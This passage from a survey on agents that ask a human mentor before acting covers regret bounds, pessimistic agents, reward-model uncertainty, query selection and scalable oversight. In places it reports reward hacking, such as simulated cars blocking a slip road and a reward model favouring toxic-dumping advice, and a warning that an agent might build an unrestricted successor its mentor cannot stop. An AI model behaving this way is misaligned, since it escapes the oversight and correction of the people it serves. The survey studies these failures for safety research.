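The positive result requires the mentor's policy to follow a learnable pattern, much as a finite dataset was sufficient only when the alignment dimension was finite. For example, an owner might delete every file older than some age, which the assistant doesn't know. The agent has to know the class of policies the mentor might be using, here one for each possible age. The class must also satisfy one of two conditions:

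1. It has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every combination of two actions. The age rule has dimension 1, because no cutoff deletes the newer of two files and keeps the older.
2. It has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure for inputs chosen by an opponent. The age rule fails here if age is continuous, because the opponent can always pick a file whose age lies in the middle of the remaining range.

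Under either condition, and with one more assumption about similar inputs, total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero.

### Asking when a state is unfamiliar

The extra assumption is local generalisation. Informally, an action that the mentor took in one state should be nearly as safe in a similar one. If states are points in an $n$-dimensional space, there must be a number $L$ such that for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

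$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

The left-hand side is the change in safety if the agent, in state $s$, does what the mentor would have done in $s'$. Similar states usually carry similar risk. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good encoding of the images would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or the encoding, but it needs an accurate measure of how far the current state is from earlier ones.

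The algorithm in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues combines this distance with an ordinary learner. In the version for two actions, each step works as follows:

1. The default learner proposes an action. It keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be using, and favours the action that the heavier policies recommend.
2. The agent searches its record of mentor answers for states in which the mentor took that same action, and finds the nearest one.
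3. If that state is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks. It takes the mentor's action and adds the state and the action to its record.
4. If the state is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.
5. With a small probability $k/T$, the agent also uses the step to train the default learner. It gets the mentor's answer and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with it.

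The second step uses only states where the mentor chose the proposed action. For example, an assistant that proposes to delete a folder has to find a similar folder that the owner chose to delete. A folder she chose to keep doesn't count, however similar it is.

The safety argument multiplies the number of mistakes by the danger of each. For a million steps in one dimension, Plaut and his co-authors set $k$ to about 32,000 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.001. Their proof has three parts, which they call reductions because each turns a harder problem into an easier one. If we ignore constants and logarithms, they give the following figures:

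- **From occasional answers to constant answers.** A learner that sees the right action after every step makes very few mistakes. If it sees only a random share $k/T$ of the answers, the bound on its mistakes rises by a factor of $T/k$, to about 32.
- **From avoiding catastrophe to ordinary learning.** The distance test ensures that each mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the danger. Thirty-two mistakes at 0.001 each add up to a total danger of about 0.03.
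- **From earning reward to avoiding catastrophe.** If the agent almost never strays from the mentor's behaviour, it visits nearly the same states as the mentor would. If it does stray, it loses at most the reward of all $T$ steps. Its regret is therefore at most about $T$ times the total danger, or 32,000.

The third reduction needs no change to the algorithm. The agent never sees rewards, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the bound on danger covers every definition of danger that satisfies local generalisation. One such definition is the risk of ending up in states the mentor would have avoided.

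Together, the reductions show that regret and the number of queries both grow no faster than $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, apart from constants and logarithms. This is slower than $T$, so the agent queries the mentor less and less often, and its average reward approaches the mentor's. The result requires no resets and allows infinitely many possible states. Regret here compares the agent's whole history with the mentor's, so if the agent ends up in Hell, the reward it loses there counts as regret even if it acts as well as possible from then on.

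### The price of dimension

The guarantee weakens quickly as the state space gains dimensions. The figures in the table omit constants and logarithmic factors, and they apply to both regret and queries.

| Dimensions $n$ | Exponent | Bound for a million steps | Steps needed for the bound to fall to 1% of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
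| 5 | 11/12 | 320,000 | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | $10^{44}$ |

If ten numbers describe the agent's situation, the theorem allows it to ask on more than half of the first million steps. An office assistant would probably need far more than ten, so the theorem allows it to ask about almost everything for as long as anyone would use it.

The cause is the number of past answers the agent needs to have one near every state. In one dimension, about 1,000 answers cover a range of length 1 at a spacing of 0.001. In ten dimensions, the algorithm widens the spacing to about 0.28 and still needs roughly 285,000 answers.

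Irreversibility does not cause this growth. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for infinite environments in which every error is recoverable. Both results rely on similarity between states, which takes much more data to exploit when states have many dimensions. Data collected before deployment could supply many of the answers. Plaut and colleagues suggest future work that uses such data to learn about familiar states and asks questions about the rest.

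Whether the algorithm asks also doesn't depend on the stakes, so it would ask about an unfamiliar newsletter heading as readily as about an unfamiliar contract. An agent that asked only when the answer was valuable could ask many fewer questions, but the theorem doesn't cover such an agent.

### Agents that reason about possible worlds

Other methods use Bayesian reasoning about possible worlds or mentors instead of distance. Like Bayesian reward learning, they require the true hypothesis to be among those the agent starts with.

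Kosoy uses a finite list of hypotheses, with finitely many states and actions. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a while. It takes an action only if every hypothesis still on its list gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. Otherwise the action might lead to a trap, so the agent lets the advisor choose.

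The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability, but it can otherwise make poor decisions. In a bandit with no traps, an advisor that acts at random would be good enough. The agent's average reward still approaches that of the best policy, so it can greatly outperform its advisor. With a planning horizon of a million steps, the bound on regret is about 32,000, but the bound on delegations is only about 32, again ignoring constants. Those constants are large, though. The one for delegations grows at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which is a factor of 1,000 for 100 hypotheses.

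Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow a countably infinite set of possible worlds, and what happens next in each world can depend on everything that has happened so far. Their agent takes the most probable worlds that together cover, say, 95% of its beliefs, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst of them. It defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

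This pessimism protects against dangers that nobody has described to the agent. For example, the agent might consider a world that is identical to the real one until somebody deletes the archive, after which all rewards are zero forever. As long as the archive exists, the agent's observations fit both worlds equally well, so they can't make it favour the real one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering the harsher world, deleting the archive has a worst-case value of zero, so it does something else or defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any event simple enough for the agent's models to detect, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it.

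The agent also ends up doing at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking falls to zero. But these results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there, and the calculations are intractable for any rich set of worlds. The comparison with the mentor starts from the agent's current situation, so it would not penalise an agent for already being in Hell.

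*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a simpler version with a definite rate. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of $-L$ is possible. After a long run of high rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. If $L = 1000$, a 0.2% chance of getting $-L$ forever is enough to trigger the handover.

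Their agent's regret against the best of several mentors grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, although this comparison also starts from the agent's current position. If $L$ is large enough, the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does. But the required $L$ doubles with each extra bit in the event's shortest description, and the main terms of the performance bound grow with $L^2$. Protecting against an event that takes ten more bits to describe therefore makes those terms about a million times larger. No computer can run the agent exactly, and it avoids good new events as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor that lacks its restrictions and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

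An agent can imitate a human without using rewards. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the agent considers several plausible models of a human demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns a 70% probability to the owner deleting a file and 30% to keeping it, while another assigns 50% to each. The agent deletes the file with probability 50%, keeps it with probability 30%, and asks with the remaining 20%. It therefore asks more often when the models disagree more.

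One experiment simulated a travel agency with three clients who leave if their restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The agent started with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

The theory is much weaker than this result. The main theorem states that an event that would be very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, but the bound is loose. Over 1,000 steps, even with the most favourable constants, it is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about $10^{-180}$.

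| Work | What the agent needs at the start | States | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | A class of policies containing the mentor's, and a measure of distance | Infinite | Average reward approaches the mentor's, at a known rate |
| Kosoy | A finite list of hypotheses containing the truth | Finite | Average reward approaches the best possible, at a known rate |
| Cohen and Hutter | A possibly infinite list of worlds and mentors containing the truth | No restriction | Probably never first to cause a given event; matches the mentor in the limit |
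| Cohen and colleagues | A possibly infinite list of demonstrators containing the real one | No restriction | Extremely unlikely events stay unlikely |

### When nobody can answer

A mentor may be unable to answer because they are asleep or have thousands of agents to supervise. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor but can always do nothing, for a reward of 0. If it acts, it earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. It knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that the rewards for acting change gradually as situations become less similar to that one.

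Their agent acts only within a certain distance of the familiar situation, and stops acting in any part of that region once the evidence shows that it does harm there. Its average regret per step approaches zero if inputs always come from the same distribution. But if every input is very far from the familiar situation, no algorithm can guarantee that result, because the agent has no safe way to explore. The method assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is reasonable for an agent that deletes files but not for one that drives a car in fast traffic.

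### Does this carry over to learning a reward?

A mentor in these models shows the agent what to do but not what is good. An agent that only copies its mentor has no proxy reward, so it can't become severely misaligned by optimising one. But it also learns less from each answer because, as with Alice's vegetables, the choice doesn't reveal the reason. An owner may keep a folder because of a court order or because she hasn't had time to look at it.

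*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* includes a theorem about this limit. When the human has fewer actions than possible preferences, her actions can't always show which preference she has. In some games with two actions and at least three preferences, an environment that adapts to the players' behaviour can force a regret of at least $T/6$ on any learning algorithm. An agent that could ask the owner for her reasons would do better, but the mentor models don't include such questions.

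The agents that can outperform their mentors use rewards that are given to them. Kosoy assumes a known reward function, and Cohen and Hutter let their agent observe its reward at every step. If that reward is a proxy, Kosoy's theorem guarantees only a high proxy score. Cohen and Hutter's agent has more protection, because it avoids unprecedented events regardless of their reward. None of these theorems covers an agent that both learns the true reward from its principal's answers and avoids irreversible mistakes.

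The theorems also depend on the mentor's competence. Plaut and colleagues write that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe. But the mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger. An owner who shows the agent how she would free some disk space only needs to know one safe way to do it, while approving a script requires her to understand what the script would do. Showing is therefore easier to do safely than approving, but it limits the agent to methods the owner already knows.

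The principal may not know a safe action if the agent has created a situation she would never have got into herself. For example, the agent might stop to ask after it has moved half of her archive to a new server and changed the passwords. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this problem for their own mentors, who have to start from whatever situation earlier policies have created.

Finally, the answer has to arrive in time. In all the mentor models, the environment doesn't change between the question and the action. A real assistant may wait hours for a reply while a deadline passes or a disk fills up, so waiting can also be an irreversible mistake. The assistant would have to ask early enough that waiting is still safe.

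## How can the agent tell where it is unsure, and what should it ask?

To decide whether a question is worth asking, an agent needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. A standard reward model outputs one number for each situation, whether it learned from a thousand similar examples or none, so the number doesn't show how reliable it is. Researchers have therefore built reward models that output a range of plausible scores, and rules that use this range to choose questions.

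### Doubt that an answer can settle

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A conventional network might predict a 50% chance that a random person will call it a rabbit either because people are evenly split or because the network hasn't yet learned which animal everyone sees. More data would change the prediction only in the second case.

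An office assistant might likewise predict a 50% chance that its owner would keep last year's newsletters. She may care so little that her answer would change from day to day, or she may have a firm view that the assistant hasn't learned. Asking is useful only if she has a firm view.

Suppose the assistant has four equally plausible reward models, and model $i$ predicts that she will say yes with probability $p_i$. If $\bar p$ is the average prediction, the variance of her answer splits exactly into two parts:

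$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) \;+\; \text{variance of } p_i .$$

The first part is noise, which would remain even if the assistant knew which model was right. The second is disagreement between the models, which the principal's answers can remove. If all four models predict 50%, the whole variance of 0.25 is noise. If two predict 5% and two predict 95%, the noise is 0.0475 and the disagreement is 0.2025, so answers could remove 81% of the variance.

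Osband and colleagues detect the difference with joint predictions, which cover several answers at once. If all four models predict 50%, two answers to the same question agree half the time. In the other case they agree 90.5% of the time, because the first answer largely reveals which models are right. The paper proves that a network can predict single answers well and still lead to decisions no better than random, while joint predictions that are accurate enough always lead to nearly optimal decisions.

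The answers can be very noisy. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) simulated raters who compare responses from a language model. When the simulator answered the same question twice, its answers matched only 62% of the time on average, about what we would see if raters split three to one on every question. The simulator represents a pool of different people, so a single owner would probably be more consistent.

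*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures uncertainty by the disagreement among value estimates and the variance among simulated annotators, and discounts a reward when either is high. Treating the two the same way makes sense for an agent that can't ask. An agent that can ask should treat them differently, because more answers reduce only the disagreement among its estimates. If the annotators disagree, someone has to decide whose view counts.

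### Building a reward model that can disagree with itself

The simplest way to get several plausible rewards is to train an ensemble of reward models for the same task. Dwaracherla and colleagues attached ten small networks, called heads, to one language model. The language model turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, and each head turns that list into a score. The heads train on the same human choices, but each starts from different random weights and is penalized for moving away from them. Where there is plenty of data, it outweighs the penalty and the heads converge. Elsewhere they keep some of their initial differences. The agent can measure the spread of the ten scores, or pick one head at random and act as if it were right.

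Sharing the language model saves storage. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models need about 90 GB, while ten heads on one shared model need about 9 GB and have 20,480 trainable parameters in total.

An agent should measure how much its heads disagree about the difference in score between two options, because they can score each option very differently and still agree on that difference. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning problems, the scores for the better of two responses had an average variance of 4.71, but the gap between the better and the worse response had an average variance of only 0.09. The models mostly differed by a constant added to both scores,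 which has no effect on choices. On ordinary chat, the variance of the gap was 2.37, so the models did disagree about how the two responses compared.

The networks in an ensemble can also agree where they have no data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if an agent has only ever received a reward of zero, all its networks may learn to predict zero, even in places the agent has never visited. They add to each network a second one with fixed random weights, and train the original network so that the sum of the two outputs fits the data.

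Suppose the fixed networks of two heads output 3 and −2 for a familiar folder whose true score is 0. The trainable networks learn to output −3 and 2, so both sums are 0. For an unfamiliar folder, the fixed networks might output −1 and 4. The trainable networks have not learned to cancel these numbers, so the heads will probably disagree. For linear models with bell-curve noise, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that a version of this procedure gives exact samples of what a Bayesian would believe. Deep networks have no such guarantee. They also warn against dropout, a popular method that switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the output varies, because this variation can stay the same however many times the same evidence is repeated.

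An epistemic neural network generalises these designs. It takes an extra random input, $z$, and the variation of its output with $z$ represents the doubt that more data could remove. In an ensemble, $z$ is just the number of the head. In the epinet, the design that Osband, Wen and colleagues propose, the output is

$$f(x,z) = \text{base}(x) + \text{learned}(\text{features},z) + \text{prior}(\text{features},z).$$

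The base is a large conventional network, and the features are numbers taken from inside it. The other two networks are small, and the prior stays fixed as before. To measure its uncertainty about an input, the agent runs the large network once and the small ones many times with different values of $z$. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters in total than two of those networks.

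### When all the heads are wrong

Heads that learn from the same data can make the same mistake. If none of the training examples involved a court order, all ten heads may have learned that old folders are rubbish. They will then agree on deleting a folder that a court has ordered the firm to keep, and an agent that asks only when they disagree won't ask. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models for language models reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards but didn't eliminate it, because every member shared some errors.

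Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, tested image classifiers on two sets of difficult photographs. The first contained images that researchers had selected because they fooled a particular type of network. An ensemble of 30 such networks was no more accurate on them than a single one. The second set showed objects outside every category in the training data. Single networks and ensembles were, on average, more confident about these objects than about familiar ones. The epinet did slightly better but could still hardly distinguish the two. These experiments didn't involve reward models, but they show that an ensemble can fail to flag unfamiliar cases in which an agent ought to ask.

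More recent tests give mixed results. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examines process reward models, which estimate after each step of a mathematical solution how likely that solution is to end in a correct answer. The models consistently overestimated this chance, especially when a weaker language model was writing the solution. Further training against measured success rates removed most of the bias and also worked on competition problems unlike those in the training data, where the other correction methods did poorly.

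Language models can also learn to state their confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) finds that rewarding a model for accurate confidence during training works much better than prompting it to reason about its uncertainty. Both studies use problems whose answers a computer can check. Measuring the calibration of a reward model for an office would require many judgements from the owner, including some about rare cases.

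Even an accurate estimate of uncertainty may measure the wrong thing. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot crossing an arena with fixed and moving obstacles, planning its route with a learned model of how its surroundings would change. When Wang penalised plans on which several such models disagreed, a standard safety measure, collisions rose from 26% to 34% of 200 episodes. Penalising plans that came close to an obstacle, according to the robot's distance sensor, reduced collisions to 1%. A small network trained on past collisions reduced them to 14%.

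The models disagreed most where the robot's view was blocked or the data was sparse, and their disagreement barely correlated with collision risk (about 0.11). Avoiding unpredictable places sometimes pushed the robot into narrow corridors that were predictable but dangerous. The difference of eight percentage points amounts to only 16 episodes, so the experiment is better evidence that the penalty didn't help than that it did harm. The experiment also concerns uncertainty about how the world moves, not about the reward, and Wang limits the conclusion to partly hidden environments with hard constraints. But the suggested remedy applies to reward models too. Before relying on a measure of uncertainty, developers should check on fresh examples whether it is high when the agent is wrong.

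Another possible warning sign is a conflict between two models with different training. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward model with the language model it is supposed to improve. For each response, the method calculates how many standard deviations its reward is from the average for that prompt, and does the same for the probability that the language model assigns to it. People then review the responses for which the two numbers differ most. In one example, the reward model gave a high score to advice on dumping toxic chemicals unnoticed, because its training had not covered environmental harm. The language model gave the advice a low probability, so the method flagged it. The method would miss a harmful response that both models favoured.

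### Which question is worth asking?

Suppose the office assistant has five heads and is considering three actions. The table gives each head's score for each action, where 0 means leaving things as they are. The assistant treats the heads as equally likely to be right and, if it can't ask, acts whenever an action's average score is positive.

| Action | Scores from the five heads | Average | Standard deviation | Chance that the truth would change the decision | Value of a reliable answer |
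|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old screen recordings | 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 0% | 0 |
| Make the newsletter heading blue | −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 40% | 0.4 |
| Delete scanned contracts | 2, 2, 2, 2, −5 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 20% | 1.0 |

An assistant that asks where its heads disagree most would ask about the recordings, even though every head favours deleting them. One that asks where the answer is most likely to change its behaviour would ask about the heading. It is best to ask about the contracts, because the answer has a one-in-five chance of preventing a loss of 5. The last column shows the value of information from the earlier section, calculated with probabilities taken from the heads. If each question carries a penalty of 0.5, the assistant should ask only about the contracts.

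Dwaracherla and colleagues compared rules of this kind for language models. For each prompt, the system wrote 100 responses and chose two for a simulated rater to compare. One rule picked the pair whose outcome the ten heads disagreed about most. It did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting responses already predicted to be poor. A rule called double Thompson sampling picked one head at random and took the response it scored highest, then did the same with another head, so both responses had some chance of being the best. This rule needed about a tenth as many questions to reach the quality that random pairs gave after 30,000.

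Robotics researchers have usually chosen the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters. But many different parameters can lead to the same behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) discusses an alternative by Wilde and colleagues, which looks for two plausible rewards where acting on the wrong one would lead to a much worse result, then asks the person to choose between the best plan under each. Alice's words suggested that she preferred short flights, but her habits suggested that she preferred cheap ones, so her choice would be between a \$9 flight that takes one hour and a \$1 flight that takes nine hours. If the assistant booked the wrong one, the penalty would be 82 points instead of 18. However, the method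 has to find the best plan for each candidate reward, which is often too slow.

Ellis and colleagues let the designer choose a function $f(w,w')$ that measures how similar two candidate rewards, $w$ and $w'$, are for the purpose at hand. For instance, $f$ could measure whether they rank the same plans in the same order. The agent then asks the question $Q$ that maximises

$$\sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\,P(q\mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w''}\big[P(q\mid Q,w'')\big]},$$

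where $q$ runs over the possible answers and the averages are over the agent's current beliefs. A question scores well if the rewards that remain plausible after the answer would all lead to similar behaviour. Information gain is a special case of this formula.

The formula is especially useful when the agent learns in one setting and works in another, as in all three of the paper's tests. The first test used artificial plans with 15 features, 10 of which were distributed differently in the second setting. In the second test, a simulated robot with one type of arm asked questions to learn where a patient wanted a spoon, and a robot with another type of arm used the learned reward. In the third, the agent learned a standard of good writing from online answers to veterinary questions and was tested on answers about philosophy. The new method beat information gain in all three tests, by up to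 85%. All the answers to the agent's questions came from simulated people, who chose the truly better option about 95% of the time. The method needs samples of complete reward functions, and Ellis and colleagues leave its extension to large neural networks to future work.

### Questions about what the agent is doing now

A question can also be useless because it is about situations the agent never reaches. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to cross an open square to a goal. When it asked about the pairs of movements on which its reward models disagreed most, these were often far from anything its current policy would do. The answers improved the reward model in general but gave the agent little help with its next step.

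The modified method asks only about the agent's most recent attempts. On the tasks below, a program that knew the true reward answered the questions. The numbers are average scores over five runs, except in the last row, which gives success rates.

| Task | Questions | Asking where models disagree most | Asking about recent behaviour | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
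| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

Results varied widely between runs, and on the door task the difference between methods was much smaller than that variation. Part of the improvement came from the new method reusing data more intensively. But in three walking and running tasks, changing only how questions were chosen helped considerably. Drawing even 20% of the questions from the agent's whole history made results worse.

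A deployed assistant should ask about the actions its current policy is likely to take next. These questions are just as relevant as questions about its recent behaviour, which come too late to prevent an irreversible mistake.

### Repairing a faulty proxy

Often the agent doesn't have to learn the reward from scratch, because somebody has already written a proxy that is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep such a proxy and learn a correction to add to it. Their method repeats four steps:

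1. Train a policy on the current, corrected proxy.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy, which may be mediocre but behaves differently.
3. Ask a person to compare what the two policies did.
4. Adjust the correction to fit the answers.

The training in the last step includes two penalties. One keeps the correction small wherever the original proxy already ranked a pair correctly. The other applies where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, and encourages the method to lower the score of the rejected behaviour instead of raising the score of the preferred one, because most flawed proxies fail by rewarding bad behaviour too much. Both penalties fade over time in case this proxy fails in another way.

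The three-state example of Marklund and colleagues shows why a few answers can be enough. With a terminal reward of 20, the faulty proxy scores staying at the instrumental goal only slightly higher than completing normal rounds. A person who sees both will prefer the normal rounds. Lowering the instrumental goal's score from 1 to just under 0.95 is enough to reverse the proxy's ranking. The proxy is still badly wrong about that state, where the true reward is −1, but its best policy is now the right one.

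Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin treatment, motorway traffic and a small grid world. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded high average speed, so the self-driving cars blocked a slip road to keep other cars from joining. After two rounds of corrections, the method beat every alternative in three simulations and matched the best alternative in traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four, even in further tests with a random reference policy. Learning a reward from scratch sometimes caught up, but in several simulations its results kept fluctuating as more answers came in.

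The results are averages over only three runs, and simulated people gave all the answers. In the insulin simulation, the repaired reward failed again with longer optimisation. The method also has to run the badly behaved policy to find its faults, which is harmless in a simulator but not with a real patient or archive.

### Asking about behaviour before it happens

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy et al., 2020) avoids this problem by showing people simulated behaviour. The system first uses recorded experience to learn a model of how the world responds to actions. It then searches this model for realistic sequences of events that would be useful to ask about. A person scores them, an ensemble of reward models learns from the scores, and the search starts again. The agent acts in the real environment only after this process has finished.

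The search looks for four kinds of sequence: those on which the reward models disagree, those with a high predicted reward, those with a low predicted reward, and those unlike any the person has already scored. A badly trained agent would try to bring about the sequences with a high predicted reward. If one of them is terrible, the person can say so before any agent acts on it. The reward models don't need to disagree for this to work, so the method can catch some errors that they all share.

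Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on handwritten digits, a navigation task with a trap, and a car-racing game. Its reward models transferred better to new starting conditions than those of earlier methods. Rahtz and colleagues (2022) then tested it with human contractors in a 3D object-collecting game, where it led to about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as standard reinforcement learning.

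This is probably the best reply to the argument that optimisation leads away from the data, because the questions cover the situations it would lead to. Someone who prefers to learn the reward up front can therefore find many loopholes before deployment. But the method can only find dangers that the learned model can generate, and the model is unlikely to generate a court order if nothing in the recorded experience resembles one. A deployed assistant could use the same technique on a smaller scale, by simulating the next hour of its plan and asking the owner about the step with the most at stake.

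### Questions that people can answer

A person can compare two short clips, like those used by Christiano and colleagues, in about four seconds. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so the person can supply up to 900 bits an hour. If the owner has to spend ten minutes reading two long activity logs, this falls to 6 bits an hour. In the insulin simulation, each of the two records was 5,760 steps long. A program can add up the rewards in each record instantly, but a doctor would struggle to compare the two records.

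Cutting the records into short clips makes the questions easier but the answers harder to interpret. A doctor shown ten minutes of treatment would judge it partly by what she expected to happen next, so her answer would reflect expected future reward as well as the reward within the clip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose whole records partly to avoid this kind of misinterpretation.

One alternative is to ask about something simpler that depends on the same preferences. Ellis and colleagues suggest asking the principal to compare two paragraphs instead of two scientific articles, and choosing the paragraphs so that the answers are informative about preferences over articles. This works for judging clarity of style but not for judging whether an article's argument holds together.

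Another is to have an AI system explain the choice. It could read both logs and tell the owner that the first plan frees more space but deletes the only signed copies of eleven contracts. She then only has to check that claim and accept or reject the recommendation. Her acceptance is better evidence that the recommendation is right if she checks carefully. Suppose 90% of the recommendations are right and she accepts 95% of those. If she also accepts 80% of the wrong ones, about 91% of the recommendations she accepts are right. If she accepts only 20% of the wrong ones, that share rises to about 98%.

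Leike and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version in 2018, in which people train AI assistants to help them evaluate harder work. To judge a novel, for instance, a person could have one assistant summarise the plot and another check the grammar. Irving and colleagues proposed debate the same year, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers. A judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may recognise it once the opposing system points it out.

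Tests with real people suggest that such help can work. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read criticism written by a language model. In a study by Khan and colleagues (2024), people answering questions about stories they couldn't read were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate between two language models that could read the stories. Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people with differing beliefs to judge claims about COVID-19. They were 10% more accurate overall with a debate than with a single AI adviser, although the gain was smaller for people sceptical of mainstream views.

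All of these tasks have answers that the researchers could check. The results show that AI help can improve a person's judgement of facts, such as whether a plan would destroy the only copy of a contract. The tasks don't test whether AI help lets people work out what they want, which has no independent answer to check against.

Written principles could save even more of the owner's time. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues wrote a short list of principles and had a language model, instead of human raters, use them to judge which of two responses was less harmful. Similarly, an owner could settle thousands of comparisons by writing that the assistant must never delete the only copy of a signed document. This rule would leave gaps, such as whether a scan counts as a copy, but the assistant could ask her about that, and she could answer in a few seconds without reading any logs.

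## What can go wrong even when the principal answers?

An agent can ask the right question in time, get an honest answer, and still do harm. It may misread the answer, it may have steered the principal towards that answer, or it may already be so sure of its estimate that no answer can change it.

### When more answers make the reward worse

Marklund and colleagues worked out what happens when a person choosing between clips also considers what would come afterward, but the learner interprets those choices with the standard choice formula, which counts only the reward inside each clip.

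They start with very short clips. Both clips in a pair begin in the same state and last one step. For example, the owner might compare a clip in which the assistant goes on redrafting a bid with one in which the firm wins the contract. Suppose she scores each clip by the reward so far plus the value of the state where it ends. The two clips share a starting state, so only the difference in value between the end states affects her choice. The learner, however, explains her choice by a difference in reward between those states. The function $\hat r$ that fits her choices best therefore satisfies

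$$\hat r(s) - \hat r(s') = V(s) - V(s').$$

Theorem 2 of the paper generalises this. If all the comparisons are of this kind and they link every state to every other, directly or through a chain, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example's terms, this is conflation of degree 1.

With the numbers used there, the owner prefers winning the contract to more redrafting about 87% of the time, and her answers reflect exactly what she wants. But the learner rewards redrafting for its value, so the agent redrafts forever. Theorem 3 shows that the best policy for the learned reward has a true average of −1, the worst possible, whenever

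$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 1/20$, this requires $M$ to be above about 1.06. The terminal goal is only worth pursuing if $M$ is above 1, so the failure begins almost as soon as the goal is worth pursuing. Frequent chances to reach the terminal goal protected the principal when the error was small, but they don't here. With $\epsilon = 1/2$, the agent still gets stuck for any $M$ above 2.33.

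Asking more questions doesn't help, because each answer only makes the estimate of the wrong function more precise. An ensemble of reward models that all use the same formula will converge on that function too, so the agent loses its reason to ask.

The two theorems cover only one-step comparisons. With longer clips, the standard method learns a mixture of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too. Christiano and colleagues noticed in 2017 that their learned rewards reflected what people expected to happen next.

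### Learning the reward and the forecast separately

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a different model of how people choose. It scores a clip by its bootstrapped return,

$$r(s_0,a_0) + r(s_1,a_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1}) + V(s_T),$$

which is the reward inside the clip plus the value that the person expects to follow from its last state. The probability of a choice is still the logistic function of the difference between two scores. But the learner now fits two functions to the choices, $r$ and $V$, and afterwards it optimises only $r$.

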